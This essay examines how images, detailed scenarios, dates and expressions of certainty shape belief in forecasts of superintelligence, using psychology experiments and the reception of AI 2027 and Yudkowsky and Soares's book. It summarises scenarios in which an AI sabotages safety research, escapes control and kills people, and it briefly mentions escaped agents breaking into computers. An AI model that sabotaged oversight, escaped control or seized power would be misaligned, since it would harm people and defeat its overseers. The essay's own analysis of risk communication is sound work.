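Robots may also be less common than the critics suppose. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues counted the people, robots and other objects in 818 pictures from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines (*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*). People made up 44% of the total in 2019 and 45% in 2022/23, while robots fell from 16% to 7%. The 668 pictures from the later period contained only 67 robots, though nearly all of these robots looked human. Only 8% of the articles on generative AI, such as ChatGPT, had a picture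 of a robot.

These were quality newspapers from one country, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues excluded tabloids because they had few illustrated articles on AI. Earlier counts disagree. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that one found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI pictures, while another, of articles from a website that collects AI news, found that robots were the most common type of picture and were becoming more common. None of these researchers looked separately at articles about extinction, where a picture of a Terminator seems more likely.

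### Pictures beside a text about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the picture beside a forecast of superintelligence and measures how likely readers think the forecast is. Hou and colleagues' 2026 experiment varied only the words. The closest is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment on 1,936 US adults in March 2020.

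Everyone in it read a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, another read a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Beside the text, participants saw one of four things:

- film villains: the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films;
- two human-looking personal robots that companies really make;
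- the logo of Apple's Siri and an Amazon smart speaker;
- no picture.

This made sixteen combinations, with about 120 people in each. Participants said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means strong support for AI.

The pictures alone made no detectable difference to average support for AI. With about 480 people per picture and a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between two pictures is about 0.11 points, so any effect of the Terminator picture was probably small.

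The combination of picture and text had a small effect. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning beside the film villains and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence beside Siri and the speaker. That gap of 0.48 overstates the effect of pictures, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups, and those groups also read different sentences. Averaged over all the pictures, support was 0.18 higher with the hopeful sentence than with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture alone, and that a matching sentence made its meaning clear.

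These findings concern support for AI, which is a poor substitute for belief in a forecast. Someone who sees a picture of the Terminator might find extinction more plausible and still want the government to fund research, perhaps into preventing it. The texts were also only a sentence or two long. Bingaman and colleagues ran the experiment more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and people who now use AI every day may react less to a picture of Ultron.

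### Photographs that prove nothing

The evidence about belief itself comes from psychology experiments that had nothing to do with AI. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. "Nonprobative" means the photograph is no evidence for the claim. A picture of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium doesn't show whether he is still alive. Students had about three seconds to judge each name. Half the students judged whether "This famous person is alive" was true, and the other half judged "This famous person is dead".

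When students didn't know a celebrity's name well, a photograph of the celebrity made them more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. The effect appeared among 92 students in New Zealand and again among 48 in Canada. In a third experiment, with 54 students, a few words describing the photograph (such as "political leader; podium") had about the same effect as the photograph. In the fourth, 70 students judged trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A picture of the subject, in this case the nuts, made the claim seem truer, mainly when the question was hard.

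Newman and colleagues suspect that a picture makes it easier to think of things related to the claim, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The pictures raised belief in a claim and in its opposite, though they gave no evidence for either. In a related experiment, Strange, Garry and colleagues put loosely related photographs beside true and false news headlines. More worryingly, these photographs led people to confidently remember events that had never happened.

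A picture may not make every warning about AI more believable, because its effect on belief in a forecast seems to depend on what is predicted. In *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future*, Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked some people whether the price of a commodity, such as manganese, was likely to have risen three months later, and others whether it was likely to have fallen. In the first two experiments, with 81 and 76 students, a photograph of the commodity raised the share of "true" answers by 5 and 7 percentage points. In the third, with 184 people online, it raised belief in price rises by 8 points and belief in price falls by only 0.2.

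Newman and colleagues concluded that photographs make good news about the future more believable and have very little effect on bad news. When people judged claims about past prices instead, photographs made both rises and falls more believable. Because a price rise is good news only to sellers, Newman and colleagues ran further experiments in which they asked people how the claims felt or reworded them to be about making a profit or a loss. In *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims*, Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues similarly found that photographs made only positive claims about people's own pasts more believable. If this applies to AI, a photograph would add more credibility to an article that promises cures than to one that warns of extinction.

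A follow-up, *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, gives another reason for doubt. Photographs made claims seem truer only when each person saw some claims with a picture and some without. Someone scrolling through a news site sees that kind of mixture, but someone who has opened a single article doesn't. Under some conditions, a photograph unrelated to the claim made it seem falser. If that happens with articles too, a picture of a humanoid robot could make a story about chatbots slightly less believable, at least to readers who know that chatbots aren't robots.

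Participants in these experiments judged single sentences within seconds, and in the price experiments they were told to go with their gut. This is fairly similar to reading headlines. A reader who spends twenty minutes on an essay has much more to go on than the picture at the top.

### Brain scans and climate disasters

Some research on brain images is relevant to the glowing brain. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel found that students rated the scientific reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it included an image of the brain, whereas a bar graph made no difference. Many people repeated the finding as a warning about how persuasive brain scans can be. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues, who included Newman and Garry, reported ten attempts to replicate it with nearly 2,000 participants. When they pooled the results with the original data, the brain image had little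 or no influence.

Newman and Garry deserve credit for helping to weaken a result they had cited a year earlier in support of their own. The failure to replicate it doesn't refute their celebrity experiments, which used short claims instead of articles, but it should make us cautious about expecting a similar effect on longer texts. An editor who puts a picture of a glowing brain above an article to make it look scientific probably gains nothing.

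Research on climate communication has also examined whether pictures make people feel able to act. In 2013, Saffron O'Neill and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain and the United States sort climate pictures from the news by how important each made climate change seem and how able to act it made them feel. Pictures of disasters, such as floods, made climate change seem important but made people feel less able to act. Pictures of energy technology, such as solar panels, made people feel more able to act. Pictures of politicians and celebrities made climate change seem less important.

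People sorted all of these pictures side by side, so the study shows how they compared the pictures, not how a single picture would change a reader's mind. The pattern is still plausible, and it is a problem for anyone illustrating AI risk, which has no obvious equivalent of the solar panel that a householder can buy. Few readers can do anything about superintelligence beyond voting, protesting or writing to a politician. A picture of robots walking through a ruined city may therefore have the same disadvantage as the picture of the flood, a problem that also arises with fear appeals in words.

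Research is divided on whether climate pictures reinforce the words beside them. Bingaman and colleagues cite one study in which pictures strengthened the text's effect on people's opinions, and another in which pictures did not change the text's effect on emotions. So this research provides no established rule to apply to AI.

### Films

A film still reminds people of a film they have probably seen. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines all three sources, so a person who follows AI researchers online counts the same as one who has only seen *The Matrix*.

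*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short campaign film that the Future of Life Institute produced with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive into the skull. Swarms of these drones later kill politicians and students. Russell then tells viewers that the film combines technologies that already exist. People have watched it online millions of times, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. The film also isn't about superintelligence, since the drones are simple machines and people choose the victims.

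Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" and use images from popular culture to draw attention to a complicated issue, according to the political science website Good Authority. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that people were just as likely to support a ban campaign when a survey question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when it referred to fully autonomous weapons, though the name did seem to affect media coverage. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had. Extinction from AI is a less familiar idea than a robot with a gun, so campaigners who warn about it may not have an existing fear to draw on.

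Documentaries probably avoid the association with fiction, because they show real people talking about real machines. *The AI Doc* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, interviews people who expect disaster, people who expect enormous benefits, and the heads of leading AI companies. Its audience would be worth studying, but no before-and-after survey of viewers appears to exist for this film or the other AI documentaries of 2025 and 2026. Ticket sales couldn't replace such a survey, because the buyers, like the audience at the Harvard book talk, chose to come.

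There are two opposite theories about how fiction affects belief. One is that it makes the danger easier to imagine, and people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. Newman and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which people thought they were more likely to catch a disease with easily imagined symptoms, such as a headache, than one with symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Superintelligence is also hard to imagine, and a film gives people something to picture.

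The other theory is that fiction makes the danger easy to dismiss, because a warning that looks like a film triggers the absurdity heuristic. If so, putting film villains beside a warning should have made people less worried by it, but in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw that combination supported AI less than any other group. Naneva's doctoral thesis also gives no sign that fiction puts people at ease. Naneva showed people identical robots and varied whether they seemed to come from fiction. People reported more negative attitudes to the robots, and to robots in general, when they thought the robots were fictional.

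This evidence is still weak, because neither experiment measured belief in a forecast. Based on what it shows so far, I think the stronger objection to Terminator pictures is that they make the wrong danger easy to imagine. People who expect an army of robot soldiers may relax when they learn that no company is building one. They might also pay little attention to software that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in the summer of 2026. A good experiment would therefore ask readers how they think the danger would come about, as well as how likely it is.

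### Choosing a picture for one article

Suppose a newspaper is about to publish a 1,500-word article on a disagreement among AI researchers. Some expect AI systems to do most AI research by 2036 and fear that people could then lose control of the results. Others think this is decades away or will never happen. The editor has six pictures to choose from.

The still from The Terminator is easy to reject, since nobody in the article expects robot soldiers. The blue brain isn't misleading in the same way, but it has nothing to do with either side's argument and probably won't make the article look more scientific. The shoggoth would only frighten readers here, though it would suit an essay on how companies train language models, where the writer has room to explain the mask.

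A portrait of an AI company's chief executive is accurate and specific, and newspaper editors like faces. But the article isn't about an executive, and most Americans distrust the people who run these companies. That distrust might spread to the researchers' forecast, although nobody has tested this. If readers respond to pictures of executives as they did to pictures of politicians in the climate study, the portrait could also make the article's topic seem less important.

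A growth curve would be useful in an article that discusses the data behind it. The editor should put it beside that discussion, with numbers on both axes and a visible break where measurement ends and forecast begins. It should also include the sceptics' forecast, because a single line rising off the top of the page shows only one side of the disagreement. Even a careful chart would be mostly decoration at the top of the article, where people see it before they have read anything.

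That leaves a photograph of two researchers checking code that an AI system has written. It passes Dihal and Duarte's tests, since it shows people doing a real job with a real system, and the job is the one that the forecast is about. It is also a little dull and makes everything look under control, which is exactly what the researchers disagree about. The editor can correct that with the caption:

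*Researchers review code written by an AI system. Some of their colleagues expect such systems to do most AI research by 2036, and fear losing control of them. Others expect neither.*

The caption needs to give both forecasts because the photograph isn't evidence for either. An editor can quickly check the choice of picture by imagining it above an article in which the sceptics are right. The photograph of the two researchers would suit that article too, unlike a picture of the Terminator.

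## Do detailed scenarios, dates and near-certainty make a forecast more believable?

A story can fill the gaps in a forecast as easily as a picture can. Someone who reads that people might lose control of AI will probably wonder how. A scenario in which a company called OpenBrain loses control of its AI in 2027, after a committee votes to keep going, gives them one answer out of thousands. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely to be exactly right, but many readers will find it more believable.

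### Why detail persuades

Take a forecast with five steps:

1. AI systems take over most programming.
2. They take over the rest of AI research.
3. One of them becomes superintelligent.
4. Its goals turn out to differ from its makers' goals.
5. It takes control away from people.

Suppose a scenario in which people lose control of AI has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the first two steps happening is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the chance of all five is about 33%. A reader can be right that each step is probable, yet the whole story is twice as likely to fail as to come true. The chance of people keeping control may still be lower than 67%, because they could lose it in some other way.

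Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but people often judge that it does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. They described a politically active woman called Linda to students, most of whom thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although the second event can't happen without the first. The break seemed more likely to the forecasters when the invasion gave them a reason for it.

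Readers who are absorbed in a story also seem to argue with it less. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the students were, the fewer false notes they found and the more they agreed with beliefs that the story implied. This held whether the researchers had labelled the story fact or fiction. The link may exist partly because people find it easier to become absorbed in a story they already agree with.

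Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People then gave better odds to the candidate whose victory they had imagined. Anyone who writes a scenario about superintelligence imagines the event for the reader, in much more detail.

None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, where detail could have the opposite effect because a strange detail may trigger the absurdity heuristic. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could ask one group how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2035, then give another group a detailed story that ends in extinction by 2035 and ask how likely that exact story is. If the second group gave the higher number, it would be making the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described.

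### A scenario with a date in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who had run the 2016 essay experiment. The scenario is a web page of dated episodes starting in mid-2025. A panel of statistics beside the text changes as you scroll, and appendices explain the forecasts of computing power, timing and the goals an AI might have.

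In the story, OpenBrain's AI systems come close to automating all programming in early 2027. China steals the leading model, which tightens the race, and over the rest of the year OpenBrain's AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. People inside the company notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people survive.

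Lifland explained these choices in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He and his colleagues knew of no other scenario that reached superintelligence in a way they found plausible. They expected a story to feel more real than an abstract argument and thought people would be more likely to finish it. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

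Almost a million people visited the story's site in the first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a post about the reactions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the story. But no one appears to have surveyed readers before and after they read it.

Lifland was less sure of the details than the story makes him seem. The writers made themselves choose a specific set of goals for the AI, and he recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone at under 50%, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. Readers would have trouble guessing this after reading about the bioweapon. The team added a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

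### Longshots multiplied together

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought it relied on storytelling where it should have given evidence. Its AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, keep improving, but he found no real explanation of how anyone builds the later ones. When one is due, the scene shifts to the president being briefed about it. Marcus also noticed that the thoughtful part was in an appendix, where only one of three forecasts gave even odds of superhuman programming by 2027.

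These are good criticisms, and Marcus himself mentioned Linda the bank teller. His arithmetic is weaker. He supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent and multiplied:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about one in 26 billion. He concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he made up. With eight steps at 50% each, the result is 0.4%, and at 80% it is 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that is excellent at AI research makes the next, better AI more likely. In August 2015, Nate Silver used the same method on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, suggested a 50% chance of surviving each and got about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Multiplying probabilities can therefore mislead sceptics, even though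 it can also correct believers. It works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Marcus was also too confident about the near future. He expected AI agents like Agent-1 to spend years as demonstrations that were still being debugged. But by September 2025, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year, according to the company.

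### Does a story expose its assumptions?

Kokotajlo's team defend detail by arguing that a specific claim is easier to attack than a vague one. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this argument to policy proposals, many of which run into difficulties once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The team themselves tried for some time to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but couldn't produce one that seemed realistic.

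Outsiders also found problems. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked why the AI in the story does nothing when it must know that its makers have caught it misbehaving. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics. Peter Johnson found that one of the forecasting models would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team replied that the model shouldn't be applied to a sloth, but admitted that they had built that part quickly and roughly. In July 2025 Lifland pushed his own date back by two years, partly because of corrections to the model.

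So the defence has some merit. But Johnson found his problem in the forecasting model, and a reader caught up in the story doesn't have to open the appendix that explains the model. His discovery is a good reason to publish the workings, but it gives less support to presenting the forecast as a thriller. Lifland was also disappointed that so few people responded with good scenarios of their own.

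Unlike an abstract argument, a detailed scenario has subplots that can distract readers. Some readers of AI 2027 drew a lesson that its writers may not have intended. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people broadly took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and cites an interview with Vance as an example.

Publishing several scenarios might reduce the danger that readers mistake one for the forecast. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives policymakers five contrasting scenarios. This is a sensible approach, but a set of five scenarios is unlikely to attract a large audience.

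### The likeliest year and the even-odds date

When the writing began, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027. By publication he had moved that date to 2028. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but that doesn't mean they thought human-level AI would probably arrive by then. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never, then 2027 is the most likely year. Yet there is an 80% chance that 2027 passes without the event, and the total chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2030.

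A story made up of likely events tends to run ahead of the even-odds date. The team give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each is unlikely on its own, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome leaves out all of them. If they are independent, though, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

and any of them could slow AI down. Lifland sees the same problem with surprises in general. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest story for any month leaves it out, but over two years it has a 52% chance of happening at least once. He thinks the scenario should probably have included more strange events, although each would have given critics something to mock.

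Kokotajlo and Lifland described their team as "highly uncertain" when they announced *AI 2027*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title gave the year without these caveats. Lifland says the title led more people to focus on the date than the team had anticipated.

### How the forecast has done

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on pace. The team had expected AI to score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

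The team graded its own forecast but resisted at least some of the temptation to be generous. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they chose a lower figure and explained why they thought it was fairer. They also admitted that one long passage was already true when they published it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The difficult part of the forecast is still to come, because the scenario's leap to superintelligence takes place during 2027.

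Nobody could have graded a vague warning this way. The team even predicted that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem, which anyone will be able to check.

### "AI expert delays timeline"

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their even-odds dates for *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI roughly as good as the top human experts at nearly all mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them:

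| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo moved his date later by between two and three years, and Lifland moved his later by about four. The forecasters should expect questions about these changes, but both are small compared with the 29 years by which Lifland had moved his date earlier between 2021 and publication.

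The newspapers covered only the delay. The Irish Examiner ran a story, also published in the Guardian, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The business magazine Inc. reported that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although in the scenario people die in 2030.

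Kokotajlo's team complained that several articles implied they had been confident about 2027, and that some compared their old most likely year with their new median, which made their forecast seem to have slipped further than it had. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The Independent made some of these errors, according to the team, but it did quote Kokotajlo saying that their timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The team accepted some of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

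In a July 2026 essay, the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Readers who remember "2027" could easily mistake this recommendation for another postponement of the forecast.

### What a missed date costs

Nobody appears to have tested whether people trust AI forecasters less after a predicted date passes or changes. The closest evidence comes from mock trials and weather forecasts. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one, until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. A witness who had been sure of the mistaken claim then lost more credibility than one who hadn't. If people judge forecasters the same way, those who claim certainty would lose more trust when they are wrong than those who express doubt.

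Weather research supports the same conclusion. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Including a probability may help. In experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people followed advice about icy roads better when it came with one. However, weather forecasters get feedback daily, whereas no one can learn from repeated experience how far to trust warnings of extinction.

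Hedging protects forecasters only if readers notice it. In comments on the AI Futures Project blog, one reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and said that the team's even-odds dates were later than 2027 and that his own was 2028. The reader replied that many others had also taken the number as a confident prediction. Both were right about the facts, and their exchange is a good argument against putting the most likely year in a forecast's title.

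A correct date might also help less than forecasters hope. Another commenter recalled an investment broker who predicted the 2008 housing crash, appeared constantly on television afterwards, and then lost his audience because people disliked his other ideas. This is only an anecdote, but it is relevant to anyone who expects events to vindicate them.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares express hardly any doubt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, and its title gives no date. But their certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence, which a person who remembers only "everyone dies" would miss. Someone could agree that superintelligence would kill everyone but think there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build it this century, which would make the chance of everyone dying that way this century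 about 20%.

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer accepts the book's claim that a truly general superintelligence would kill everyone, but she bets that nobody will succeed in building one. She still thinks it is outrageous that companies are trying. She found the book important but maddening, because it proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

The reviewer argues that the conclusion depends on premises Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend in their book. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals of its own. Their conclusion also requires that the AI be able to destroy us, have goals that would lead it to do so as a side effect, and get past every existing safety plan. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs four premises, you have to be almost 99% sure of each one, given the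 others. Before reading the book, the reviewer was unsure whether companies could give an AI the right goals, and she was still unsure afterwards.

Barnett and colleagues are much more hostile. In the chapter with the main argument, they counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, and they said the chapter contained effectively no empirical research. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues complain that an extended metaphor is hard to refute. They also say the method is closer to theology than science, because the theory makes no predictions that anyone can test before it is too late.

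The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest. The friendlier reviewer also had to reconstruct half the argument herself, and wished the book had a better editor. She thought the story of Sable made its point well, since Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to say that they aren't predicting those particular events, but she preferred her own comparison of people trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning to trick their parents. Parables seem to help with the claim that a much smarter opponent would win, which readers may struggle to imagine, but not with the claim that it will have the wrong goals, for which readers want evidence.

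Barnett and colleagues go too far in treating the lack of tests as enough to reject the argument. As one commenter replied, an argument about machines that don't exist yet has to rely partly on logic. But their criticism does show why the dates in *AI 2027* were useful. Critics could check Kokotajlo's forecast against them and say it was running late, which they can't do with Yudkowsky and Soares because they give no dates.

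Yudkowsky states the danger so strongly because he thinks it sounds insane to say that AI might end all life and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. He thinks a plain call for a ban would be more popular. The reviewer doesn't know whether he is right about public opinion. But Yudkowsky's case for a ban doesn't need near-certainty. He compares superintelligence to a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing, which you would ground before running any tests. If 50% is enough to justify grounding the plane, a writer who believes the risk is 95% but can defend only 50% can argue from the lower number without weakening the case for a ban.

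### One hour at Harvard

The book talk that Kestin and Soares studied took place on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, partly using objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the 89 who completed both questionnaires estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies can carry on largely unimpeded.

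The reported median estimate rose from 50% to 70% in one evening, but the way answers were recorded could exaggerate the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. If the person in the middle of the ranking had gone from 59% to 61%, the reported median would have risen by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

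The newcomers, whose views moved most, also became more confident. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little about the subject, compared with 0.3 overall. Kestin and Soares take this rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It also looks like the easiness effect, since an hour is a short time to master a question that divides researchers. Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew more tended to give lower estimates, so the talk had moved newcomers away from the best-informed people in the room.

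The audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the paper as well as the book. Because everybody heard the same talk, the study also couldn't show whether near-certainty helped. To find out, Soares could split an audience at random and give each half the talk separately, saying "will" to one and "could well" to the other.

### "A 10% chance of extinction"

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce readers' trust less than writers often fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed people figures such as the UK's unemployment rate, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower.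 A numerical range had little or no effect on trust.

People also disagree about what words for probability mean. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses in its reports. The panel defines "very likely" as at least 90%, but readers typically took it to mean much less, even when they could consult the definitions. They took "very unlikely", which the panel defines as 10% or less, to mean much more. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words, and a later study across 24 countries also supported using both.

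Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company had in mind, since wording such as "we expect" sounds like more than 50%. One reader could take that as 55% and another as 95%, and they would draw different conclusions if 2027 passed without such AI.

The sentence "There is a 10% chance of extinction from AI" should keep its number, because a verbal substitute could make the risk sound too small or too large. On the climate panel's scale, 10% is just low enough to count as "very unlikely", but hardly anyone would describe a plane with a 10% chance of crashing that way, and the phrase would hide the reason for mentioning the risk. "A real danger" would stress the risk without showing how probable it is. Such wording can affect decisions even when the perceived probability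 barely changes. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although they gave the two phrases similar probabilities.

But the 10% also sounds like a measurement. Van der Bles's unemployment figures came from surveys of workers, whereas there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a risk. Readers need to know who made the estimate, what period it covers and whether it assumes that governments do nothing. A range such as "1% to 30%" would be more honest, but it would mostly reflect disagreement among experts. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of research on science communication found that disagreement tends to make messages less persuasive, while ordinary margins of error usually don't. The reassuring result about unemployment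 may therefore not apply to forecasts of AI risk.

A survey result is easier to defend than a bare 10%. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question as the Harvard audience, without the assumption that companies carry on unimpeded. A writer could report it like this:

*In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity was 5%. The average was 16%, because some gave much higher figures. The question set no deadline.*

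A writer who personally believes 10% can add that as a guess, with a deadline and a reason.

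## Does frightening the reader work?

A reader may accept that there is a 5% chance of extinction and then stop reading because the thought is unpleasant. Health campaigners have long faced this problem with cancer and road accidents. Researchers use the term *fear appeal* for a message that stresses a threat to change people's beliefs or behaviour. In most experiments, fear appeals persuade people a little, and they work better when they tell people what they can do about the danger. Very few of these experiments concern AI.

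### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three ways people defend themselves against an alarming message: they stop paying attention, turn on the person who delivered it, or avoid the subject and play down the threat.

The communication researcher Kim Witte later tried to explain why people sometimes do this and sometimes deal with the danger instead. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes her *extended parallel process model*, which works like this:

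1. The reader judges the threat. How bad would it be, and how likely is it to affect them? If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they take no further interest.
2. If the threat seems serious, the reader judges the remedy. Would it work, and could they carry it out?
3. If they think so, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer.
4. If they don't, they try to control their fear. They may avoid thinking about cancer, deny that they are at risk, or decide that somebody is manipulating them.

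In this model, a bigger threat produces a stronger reaction, but people's faith in the remedy determines the kind of reaction. Witte's *critical point* is the moment when the threat starts to outweigh the remedy in a person's mind. Someone who trusts sunscreen completely never reaches it, and becomes more willing to use sunscreen as the threat grows. Someone who has no faith in any remedy reaches it at once. Someone with moderate faith follows the message until the threat seems overwhelming, then gives up.

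Superintelligence looks like a hard case for frightening messages. Witte suggested that people feel most threatened and least able to protect themselves when a danger is both dreadful and poorly understood, as with nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public in one. Readers of an article about AI risk may also want to hear less about the danger and more about what anyone can do about it.

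A remedy is useless, though, to someone who doesn't believe in the threat. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer, and testing for it is simple and cheap. In 1988, US officials urged most households to test for it, but few did, because people didn't think their own homes were at risk. Someone who considers superintelligence science fiction has much the same reason to ignore a remedy.

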